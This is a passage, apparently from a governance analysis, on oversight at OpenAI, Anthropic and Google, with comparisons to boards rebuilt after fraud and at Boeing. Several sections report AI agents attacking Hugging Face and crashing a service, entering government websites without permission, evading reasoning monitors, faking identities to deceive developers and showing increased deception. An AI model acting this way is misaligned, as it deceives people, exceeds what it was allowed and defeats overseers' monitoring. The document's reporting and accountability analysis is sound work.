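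By 4 July, agents had knocked out an internal service. Part-time directors can't fairly be expected to hear about every suspicious log entry, but this incident was serious enough to report to the committee before testing resumed. The remedy depends on whether executives reported it. If they did and the committee agreed to the restart, its judgement was poor. If they did not, the committee needs a rule about which incidents must reach it.

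OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. On 26 August the company published its findings in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as a separate investigation by the independent evaluator METR. OpenAI also released a technical report on the intrusion, its response and its plans. The technical report has no section on what directors knew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it also contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi.)

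This put the committee in an awkward position, because a full investigation would have had to examine whether the committee's own oversight had failed. Someone from outside the board could have handled that part.

### The August pause and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It slowed development as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

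OpenAI had good evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that in a test modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor. It was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also had to devise safeguards as it went along, because it had not yet written its standard for Critical models.

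A strong safety committee might still have approved Astra's release, but it should have examined it closely. OpenAI publicised the committee's review of o1 in 2024, but its two main posts on Astra's safety do not mention the committee. The committee may have reviewed Astra without publicity, which the agreements with the attorneys general allowed. Paul Christiano, who might have added to the scrutiny, joined the committee six days after the release.

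The federal government's influence on OpenAI's releases was easier to see. In June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the Trump administration's request, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). In August OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about its plan to delay Astra.

### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra

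In late September OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. Then, on 28 September, it said it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The company credited its researchers with raising the concerns. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models.

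This evidence suggests that management made the decision. Release decisions normally belong to the chief executive or a delegate, Jain works for management, and the concerns came from staff. The press accounts do not identify who made the final decision or mention a committee vote. Committee members may still have asked for the tests that the model failed, or told executives that they would object. Kolter had described that kind of informal influence at the trial, but nobody has said publicly that it happened here.

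The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. It is good evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch, but it shows little about the committee, because directors only need to use their veto when executives want to go ahead.

Jackson argues that no private company should make such a decision alone, and points to findings about the model OpenAI did release. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's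 own finding that Astra was better behaved than Sol. The committee would need its own advisers to work out why the test results differed.

### The complaint under SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the argument.

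OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It defines three tiers for each risk except manipulation, which has none yet. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but did not publish a tier for any of these releases. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

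OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had tested all these models under the older Preparedness Framework and published the results. It said the newer document explained how the company's practices matched legal requirements.

That defence works fairly well for cyberattacks. The two frameworks define the top level in almost the same words, so by rating Astra as Critical, OpenAI in effect announced the highest tier. The newer framework also leaves some room for judgement, because OpenAI promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

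The defence is much weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not rate as a category of its own. A model in the second tier can, among other things, reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI had found that Astra could sometimes evade such detection when told to. If OpenAI had published a rating, it would have had to say whether "sometimes" was enough for the second tier, which the public had good reason to want to know at the time.

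The committee sees important changes to this framework, but OpenAI's rules do not state that the committee checks whether staff follow the framework. Checking would have taken little expertise, because a director only had to ask where the ratings were.

### State and federal inquiries

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta then served OpenAI with a subpoena for more information about the security of its models. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, privacy and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

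Bonta later sued, alleging in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". He says OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to companies whether or not a charity controls them. But Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as OpenAI Group. The committee belongs to the Foundation, so what its members knew could become evidence.

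### Why a quiet committee is hard to judge

A committee may have no public vetoes on its record because executives fear it and avoid provoking it, or because it always defers to them.

Outsiders can learn little from a year without a public veto. Suppose someone thinks the committee is equally likely to be strong or deferential. A deferential committee never issues a public veto, and we can assume that a strong one does not need to in nine years out of ten. After one year without a veto, the chance that the committee is deferential rises only from 50 to about 53 per cent (1 ÷ 1.9).

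The events of 2026 reveal more about the committee's influence than the lack of a veto does. If executives feared the committee, they would probably have been careful before problems arose. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, with no public sign of a fight, fits that explanation. The July attack is harder to reconcile with it, because staff ran dangerous tests without full monitoring and resumed them three days after agents had crashed a server. The committee may have had influence over releases, which it reviews, but very little over internal testing, which it may not have heard about until too late.

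Kolter's two formal delays are also evidence that the committee was not completely deferential. They would be stronger evidence if one of them had involved a model that executives were eager to release.

### Fired staff and outside assessors

How much the committee knows about what happens inside OpenAI depends partly on whether employees feel safe speaking openly. Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

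OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for opening an executive's email, using access OpenAI had granted her for recruiting. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and warned that their dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

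Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and safety staff can break rules like anyone else. But even justified dismissals could discourage honest colleagues. The committee could have reassured staff by reviewing the dismissals itself and announcing whether it agreed with them, without giving private details.

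The outside assessors who arrived in November may be more willing to speak freely because OpenAI does not employ them. Their terms are better than those of earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
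| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception |

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affected its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

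In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises the committee a complete, unredacted version of its findings. Transluce takes complaints about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI and can then escalate them to executives and the committee. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

The committee should therefore get Transluce's findings without edits by management, though not necessarily before management sees them. OpenAI has the right to read the report before publication, and Transluce does not say who will deliver the full version to the committee. OpenAI also approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access, so executives can still limit what Transluce finds.

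Unredacted findings matter most for models that OpenAI does not release. Transluce cannot publish its results on those models, so the committee may be the only reader outside management. One such model was behind most of the July attack. Goodfire's work is less likely to give the committee an independent view, because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he pledged to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of that pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers agree. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its first assessment was due to start in early December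 and lasts six weeks, and it plans a broader one in early 2027.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A few dated records would show much more about the committee than another announcement of its powers.

| Record | If the committee restrains executives | If it defers to them |
|---|---|---|
| The two formal delays | Executives wanted to release sooner and had to wait | Staff needed the extra time anyway |
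| Briefings before releases | Directors saw test results while the launch date could still move | Directors saw them after OpenAI had promised a date |
| The July incident | Directors heard about the crash on 4 July and set conditions for a restart | Directors learned of it after the attack, or approved the restart without questions |
| GPT-6 Astra | Their questions led to stronger safeguards | They accepted management's plan unchanged |
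| GPT-6.1 Astra | They had asked for the tests it failed, or warned that they would object | Management told them once it had decided |

Some of these records could be read in more than one way. Directors who heard nothing about the July crash may have been willing to act but badly informed. The best test would be a case in which executives wanted to proceed, and the committee knew the main facts in time and had to decide whether to agree.

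OpenAI could publish much of this without revealing how to misuse a model. Its agreements with the attorneys general require an annual public report on progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report to explain the committee's part in the July incident, list its delays and describe its staff and budget. The campaigners also want to see the board resolution that defines the committee's powers, and to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

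Investigators may be the first to get the committee's records. The two delays became public because Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit, and Bonta can now seek the committee's minutes in his own lawsuit.

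## How Anthropic and Google changed their oversight bodies

Most of OpenAI's old directors left within a week. Four of the five original members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, have also left, but gradually and without a public quarrel. Google closed outside oversight bodies without replacing them.

### How trustees choose their successors

The trust has five seats. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes its rules, based on the final prospectus for Anthropic's share sale in November 2026. Sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed any number of times.

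Trustees must notify the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board before they make an appointment. In January 2026 Anthropic said that trustees choose new colleagues "in consultation with Anthropic". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires independent directors to do this committee's work, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board, and this exemption allows an executive to sit on the committee.

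The company may know about a conflict of interest that the trustees have missed, and receiving notice does not let it veto a candidate. But notice also lets an executive object privately to someone who would help oversee her.

The short terms make trustees depend more on one another than on executives. If the trustees also decide on renewals, three of them could drop a fourth who kept demanding action, or one who had stopped paying attention.

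### Who has served on the trust

The first five trustees, named in 2023, were Neil Buddy Shah, Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Paul Christiano. Matheny left in December 2023. Christiano left in April 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government and is now a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Only Shah remains, and he chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.

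| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joins |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joins |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joins |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins |

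Stubbs filled one of two open seats, and Cuéllar's was still empty when Anthropic published its prospectus. Three of the four trustees at that point had joined since June 2025. Routine turnover can change an oversight body almost as much as a crisis can, but it gives new members time to learn from longer-serving ones.

The trust has also lost technical knowledge of AI safety. Its members now have expertise in global health, national security, central banking and physics, and none has had a career in AI safety research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good-governance body, not an AI safety body. Trustees mainly choose directors, which requires good judgement of people, but they also have to recognise when a director has accepted a weak safety argument.

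Cuéllar's departure is the most awkward. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he served for about seven months before becoming Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Governments have sometimes freed a seat on a court by offering a judge a better job, and a company could remove a trustee the same way. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic wanted Cuéllar off the trust, and the remaining trustees, not the company, choose his successor.

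A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Anthropic calls the trust independent, and its trustees hold no stake in the company, but the rule against holding a stake does not stop them from taking a salaried job there later. Anthropic could require former trustees to wait a year or two before taking one.

### What the trustees can do

Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors since February 2026. Anthropic confirms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* that the trust can generally remove these directors as well. That makes the trust stronger than a body that only fills vacancies, because it can remove a director it has lost confidence in before the director's term ends.

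If the trustees think Anthropic is about to release a model too early, they cannot order a delay. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company's leaders and ask the directors they elected to intervene. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them with people who will. Four directors voting together could normally delay the release or dismiss the chief executive.

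This process could take weeks, so it suits a long disagreement about strategy better than a dispute over next week's launch. The trust gets early warning of some decisions. For example, Anthropic must notify it before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to loops.

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board could act faster. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, and neither works for the company. But if Delaware's default voting rules apply, a committee of two can act only when both members attend and agree. Adding a third member who knows the technology would make it harder for one member to block the committee.

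The trust's majority on the board has also been weaker in practice than on paper, because an empty seat let the chief executive break ties. Jay Kreps resigned from that seat in May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had still not filled it in early October.

The vacancy mattered because Anthropic filed confidentially for a share sale on 1 June and then planned special voting rights for its founders. Dario Amodei could not use his tie-breaking vote on matters in which he had a conflict of interest, which probably included those rights. If so, the trust's three directors could have blocked the plan by voting together, and with a fourth director they could have insisted on a different one. There is no public sign that they wanted to do either.

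One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval under the prospectus. Whoever can withhold that approval can limit the trust to three of the seven directors, short of a majority.

### What the share sale gave the founders

The share sale closed on 20 November, after investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). The company now has five classes of shares.

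| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

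Anthropic's seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own roughly a tenth of the company but hold a majority of the general vote, which fills the three board seats that the trust does not. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing that majority.

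The founders have to act together to use their special share. If most of them cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will make it harder for outside shareholders to replace the board quickly.

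Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, and both supply its computing power. A reasonable argument for the founders' share and the non-voting Class N is that, without them, large shareholders could push for faster releases or elect directors who would.

But two of Anthropic's founders are also its chief executive and president, whom the board supervises. Outside shareholders need the founders' help to replace directors who defer too much to these two, so the trust is the only other body that can choose directors to check them.

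### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic explained in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats on the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley and colleagues, 2023), an account by lawyers who advised on the design, presents the shareholders' power as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement.

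Critics worried that the failsafe could make the trust powerless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, because it had not published the details. The title overstates the problem, since a body that elects directors has real power unless someone assembles a supermajority against it. But the complaint about secrecy was sound. In October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

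The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter make nearly the opposite criticism in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from investors and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter fear that these individuals will provoke a fight, lose it and leave their own cause worse off, as they think OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

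In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Gioino (2026) reports that Fried prefers Anthropic's version because a supermajority of investors can end the trust and remove its directors. Fried expects that threat to make the trustees back off before they go too far. He adds that some board decisions need more than a simple majority, so the trust's four directors cannot always decide the outcome. But he warns that having to win the trust's agreement could slow a company in a fast-moving business.

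Fried said this in June, before Anthropic revealed the founders' share. That share changes who can make the threat. Outside investors now have less than half of the general vote, so they cannot form a supermajority without the founders. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, so control of the failsafe now rests mainly with people who work at Anthropic.

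That may be better for safety than a failsafe controlled by investors, because many of Anthropic's founders and staff joined out of concern about AI. But it is worse for accountability, because a check on executives is much weaker when they can help disable it.

Anthropic's charter appears to give employees a version of the power that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, September 2026) reported that employees' special shares would break ties on some corporate issues. A vote under known rules is fairer to trustees than an overnight ultimatum. But Anthropic's employees, like OpenAI's, may own shares whose value depends on the decision.

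If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, he would need at least three other founders to agree on how to vote their share, and the employees to support them, to reverse the decision through this route. Altman also needed the employees' support, but he did not have to persuade a group of co-founders with a formal vote. If Amodei had misled his colleagues as well as the board, the need for the other founders' agreement could protect the trust.

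### Whether anyone has tested the trust

Fried told Gioino in June that Anthropic's structure had not been tested, and by the time of the share sale the trustees and the company's executives had not clashed publicly. The trustees have never publicly removed a director or opposed a model release. They may have influenced decisions in private, as Anthropic says they are supposed to, but their silence is as hard to interpret as that of OpenAI's safety committee.

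Anthropic's first *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses how well the company serves its stated purpose, ends with a commentary by the trustees. In future reports, they could list the decisions they reviewed, the advice they gave and whether executives followed it. This would be more informative than a statement of support and would not need to reveal how any model works.

### DeepMind's health reviewers

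Google's changes began with an outside panel that DeepMind set up in 2016 to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel could publish its findings but had no power to stop the work. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that warned doctors about patients at risk of kidney injury. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients.

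Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired the panel. Its members were unpaid, but they could commission their own experts, and they published annual reports. In July 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it shared the records. A year later the panel pressed DeepMind to be clearer about its business model and its relationship with Google's parent company, Alphabet.

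In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. DeepMind had promised never to link patients' data to Google's products or accounts, so critics saw the move as a betrayal. DeepMind replied that hospitals would still control the data. It also closed the panel, saying a body designed for a British organisation was unlikely to suit a global one.

That explanation has some merit, since a panel built around British hospitals might have struggled to oversee work in many countries. But the move to Google was the change the public most needed an independent body to examine. Google did not appoint an equivalent outside panel for its health business. The hospitals' contracts and the regulator remained, but neither replaced the panel's work of questioning the company's wider plans and publishing the answers.

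### The council that never met

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on applying its AI principles. Google had published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a military drone project. The council was to meet four times in 2019 to discuss issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

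The conflict was over the council's members. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Some also objected to a member who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council a few days after its announcement.

Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it. The company said the council could not work as it had hoped "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

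The petition asked Google to remove James, but the company dissolved the whole council. It could have replaced her or let an independent group choose the members, though either choice would have angered people who wanted a politically varied council. Google had chosen the members itself, so employees and the public had little reason to accept the selection as fair.

Google lost little oversight when it dissolved its external council, which could only advise and never met. Decisions about sensitive projects stayed with its internal reviewers, including a group of senior executives called the Advanced Technology Review Council. The reviewers knew the projects well, but they reported to the leaders who wanted to sell them.

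### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

DeepMind's founders had wanted independent oversight since the company's sale in 2014, when Google agreed to create an ethics board. Google never published a list of the board's members. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the founders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy, arguing that a single company should not control powerful AI. One idea was a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups.

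Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told staff about the decision in spring 2021. According to the Journal, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Google had little reason to give up control of DeepMind, largely because it owned the company and paid for its research. In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million and its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders could have resigned, but they could not have taken DeepMind's technology with them. Altman's threat to leave OpenAI was stronger because he could have resumed much of the same work at Microsoft.

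Google tried and failed to create an oversight body, rather than packing or dismantling an existing one. The failure still affects how much weight to give the company's later safety rules, because the people who can change those rules also run the business.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind.

### Who oversees AI safety at Google

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets rules for AI abilities that could cause severe harm. Under the version published in February 2025, staff test models for early signs of those abilities and prepare a response plan if they find them. Internal bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council, review and approve the plan.

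These councils can be useful, particularly if their members understand the models and will argue with colleagues. But they are part of management, and the framework does not give an outside trust, a charity or a committee of independent directors the right to stop a release.

Alphabet's board can intervene in anything its subsidiaries do, but in 2025 it had no committee devoted to AI safety. Its Audit and Compliance Committee handled major risks in general. In 2024 shareholders voted down a proposal to add AI oversight to that committee's charter. The proposal could not have passed without votes from Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who held just over half of Alphabet's votes.

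In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. An outside council with the right to publish its findings could have asked why, and whether internal reviewers had objected. Google may have had good reasons, but employees and journalists had to press for them without access to the internal discussion.

### Turnover, closure and sudden replacement

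The six questions for telling packing from repair give different answers for each company.

| Question | Anthropic's trust | Google's outside bodies | OpenAI's board and committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did those overseen bring about the change? | No sign of it, though Anthropic hired one trustee | Yes, the company closed them | Largely, with employees and Microsoft |
| Who chose the replacements? | The remaining trustees, after notifying the company | Nobody replaced the outside members | The old board and Altman, with advice from Microsoft |
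| Did an independent inquiry publish findings? | There was no public dispute to examine | No | A law firm investigated, but OpenAI published only a summary |
| Did the body gain or lose power? | It gained a board majority, but founders and employees can overrule it | The bodies ceased to exist | The safety committee gained power over releases |
| Can an outsider enforce the terms? | Some long-term shareholders can | No | Two attorneys general can |
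| Has the body acted against management's wish? | Not publicly | The health panel published criticism | The committee formally requested two delays |

Turnover among Anthropic's trustees looks least like packing, because the company's executives do not choose them and nobody is known to have forced one out. Enforcement is weaker. Under the original trust agreement, the company and groups of shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce the trust, but those shareholders may have little reason to sue if the trustees neglect safety and profits rise. No attorney general has an agreement with Anthropic like the one California's has with OpenAI.

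Google's closures loosely resemble what Kosař and Šipulová call emptying a court, but unlike a court, neither body could bind the company. Google could close them with little difficulty, while OpenAI's executives had to bargain with directors who held legal control.

OpenAI's board replacement looks most like packing, but it has also received the most scrutiny, including sworn testimony and conditions from two states. Anthropic's quieter changes have produced no comparable testimony. A trustee could have left over a disagreement at the end of a one-year term, and the public might never have known why.

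## What happened at other companies that rebuilt their boards

The changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too few and too recent to show what usually happens after a company replaces its overseers. Hundreds of companies in other industries have rebuilt their boards after accounting scandals, and researchers have tracked the results for years. Boeing is a closer match for OpenAI because its board created a safety committee after two fatal crashes, and a later accident tested that committee.

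### Boards after an accounting fraud

Farber (2005), in *Restoring trust after fraud*, compared a control group with 87 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had identified as manipulating their accounts. In the year before the fraud came to light, the fraudulent companies had fewer outside directors, and their chief executive was more likely to chair the board. Their audit committees, which oversee a company's accounts, met less often and had fewer financial experts.

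Three years after their fraud was detected, the companies had caught up with the control group in outside directors, and their audit committees met more often. Investors' trust took longer to recover. Farber measured it by how many financial analysts followed each company and how much of its stock large institutions held, and neither increased.

The results for share prices were more encouraging, since companies that improved their governance had better returns even after Farber accounted for differences in profits. Shareholders may have been rewarding better oversight, but well-run companies may also be quicker both to repair their boards and to recover.

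A study described in CPA Practice Advisor (2014) measured trust by how strongly share prices reacted to unexpected profits, because good results move a company's share price less if investors doubt its figures. After companies made major corrections to their accounts, the reaction was 56 per cent weaker on average over the next 11 quarters. This weakening was greatest in the first year and smallest in the third, so trust returned slowly.

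Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, points out that Farber's control group was not matched by performance. This weakens the comparison because companies caught in fraud are often doing badly, and struggling companies tend to change their directors anyway. Srinivasan also notes that, in an earlier version of Farber's study, the fraudulent companies still had fewer financial experts on their audit committees four years later.

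Directors' expertise may matter more than their independence. In *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals*, Agrawal and Chadha compared 159 American companies that had corrected their published earnings with 159 that had not. Companies with more independent boards and audit committees were no less likely to correct their earnings, but companies were less likely to do so if an independent director had a background in accounting or finance.

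Together, these studies suggest that companies first make the changes that are easiest to count. A company can add an outside director within months and report a more independent board while its audit committee still lacks members who can spot a suspicious figure. OpenAI's rebuilt board had a similar gap in AI safety expertise until Kolter joined.

Companies accused of other offences also gave outside directors a larger share of the seats on their boards and monitoring committees. *Governance and Performance Changes after Accusations of Corporate Fraud* (Marciukaityte, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2006) found this among American companies charged with fraud or regulatory violations between 1978 and 2001. The companies' stock later performed about as well as that of comparable companies, although the new directors may not have been the reason.

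### How many directors leave

Srinivasan counted departures at 409 American companies that restated (corrected) their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. A correction that lowers past profits usually means the company had exaggerated them. Other corrections raise past profits or are technical, such as those that follow a new accounting rule.

| Type of company | Companies | Outside directors | Left in the three years before | Left in the three years after |
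|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered its past profits | 264 | 1,272 | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Raised its past profits | 69 | 332 | 15.7% | 27.8% |
| Made a technical correction | 76 | 412 | 13.9% | 18.6% |
| Made no correction but performed similarly to the first group | 264 | Not stated | Not stated | 33% |

Poor performance explains part of the director turnover at companies that restated their profits downward, since a third of outside directors also left companies that performed similarly but made no restatement. The remaining difference of about 15 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the restatements themselves increased turnover.

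Audit committee members, who had been responsible for the accounts, were more likely to leave when the accounting error was larger or covered a longer period. Outside directors of companies that revised their reported profits downward also lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards.

The courts did much less to hold outside directors responsible. Shareholders' class actions named only 68 of the 1,272 outside directors at these companies as defendants. In every settlement whose terms Srinivasan could find, the directors paid nothing themselves.

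*A Changing of the Guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) also found that after a material restatement, directors were about 70 per cent more likely to leave than those at matched companies, and chief executives and finance chiefs were more than twice as likely. Executives therefore faced a greater risk than the directors who supervised them, the reverse of what happened at OpenAI.

Srinivasan had to leave out 187 companies that stopped filing reports because they had merged or left the stock exchange. So the results may not apply to the worst failures, where an entire board can disappear along with the company.

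### Cleaning house or leaving early

These figures don't show whether directors were forced out or chose to leave. A board may replace directors to win back investors, or directors may leave to protect their reputations and avoid the work of rescuing a troubled company. Companies rarely give the real reason, and Srinivasan could not rule out that many departures were voluntary.

For a doctoral dissertation, Jo-Ellen Pozner studied which directors left large and medium-sized American companies that restated earnings between 1997 and 2003. Outside directors were more likely to leave if the board was more independent, which Pozner interprets as a sign that they chose to go. Executives on the board were more likely to leave if they could plausibly be blamed and the chief executive was weak, which suggests that they were forced out.

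The evidence on outside directors is indirect. An independent board might also be stricter with its own members, which would produce the same pattern. The result for executives is easier to interpret and suggests that a powerful chief executive can shield colleagues from blame.

It is also unclear whether directors who resign mid-term were forced out. Srinivasan found that a fifth of outside directors at companies with staggered board terms left before their terms ended. Colleagues or large investors may have asked them to resign, even though shareholders had not voted them out at an annual meeting.

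### Boeing creates a safety committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A temporary board committee then spent five months reviewing how Boeing designed and built its aircraft. In August 2019, the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee safety from design and manufacture to maintenance (Boeing, 2019).

The committee's first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral who knew about dangerous machinery from serving on nuclear submarines. But he had also been on the board when the crashes happened, and shareholders later sued him and other directors. In October the board recruited another retired admiral, John Richardson, and Boeing announced that he would join the new committee. Richardson had led the US Navy until that August and had no part in the board's earlier decisions.

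That month the directors also removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, as chair and gave the post to another director, David Calhoun. Calhoun said the board had "full confidence" in Muilenburg, according to Boeing. By the end of the year Muilenburg had left, and Calhoun, who had been one of the directors supervising Boeing's management before the crashes, succeeded him as chief executive.

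### The 2021 ruling on the old board

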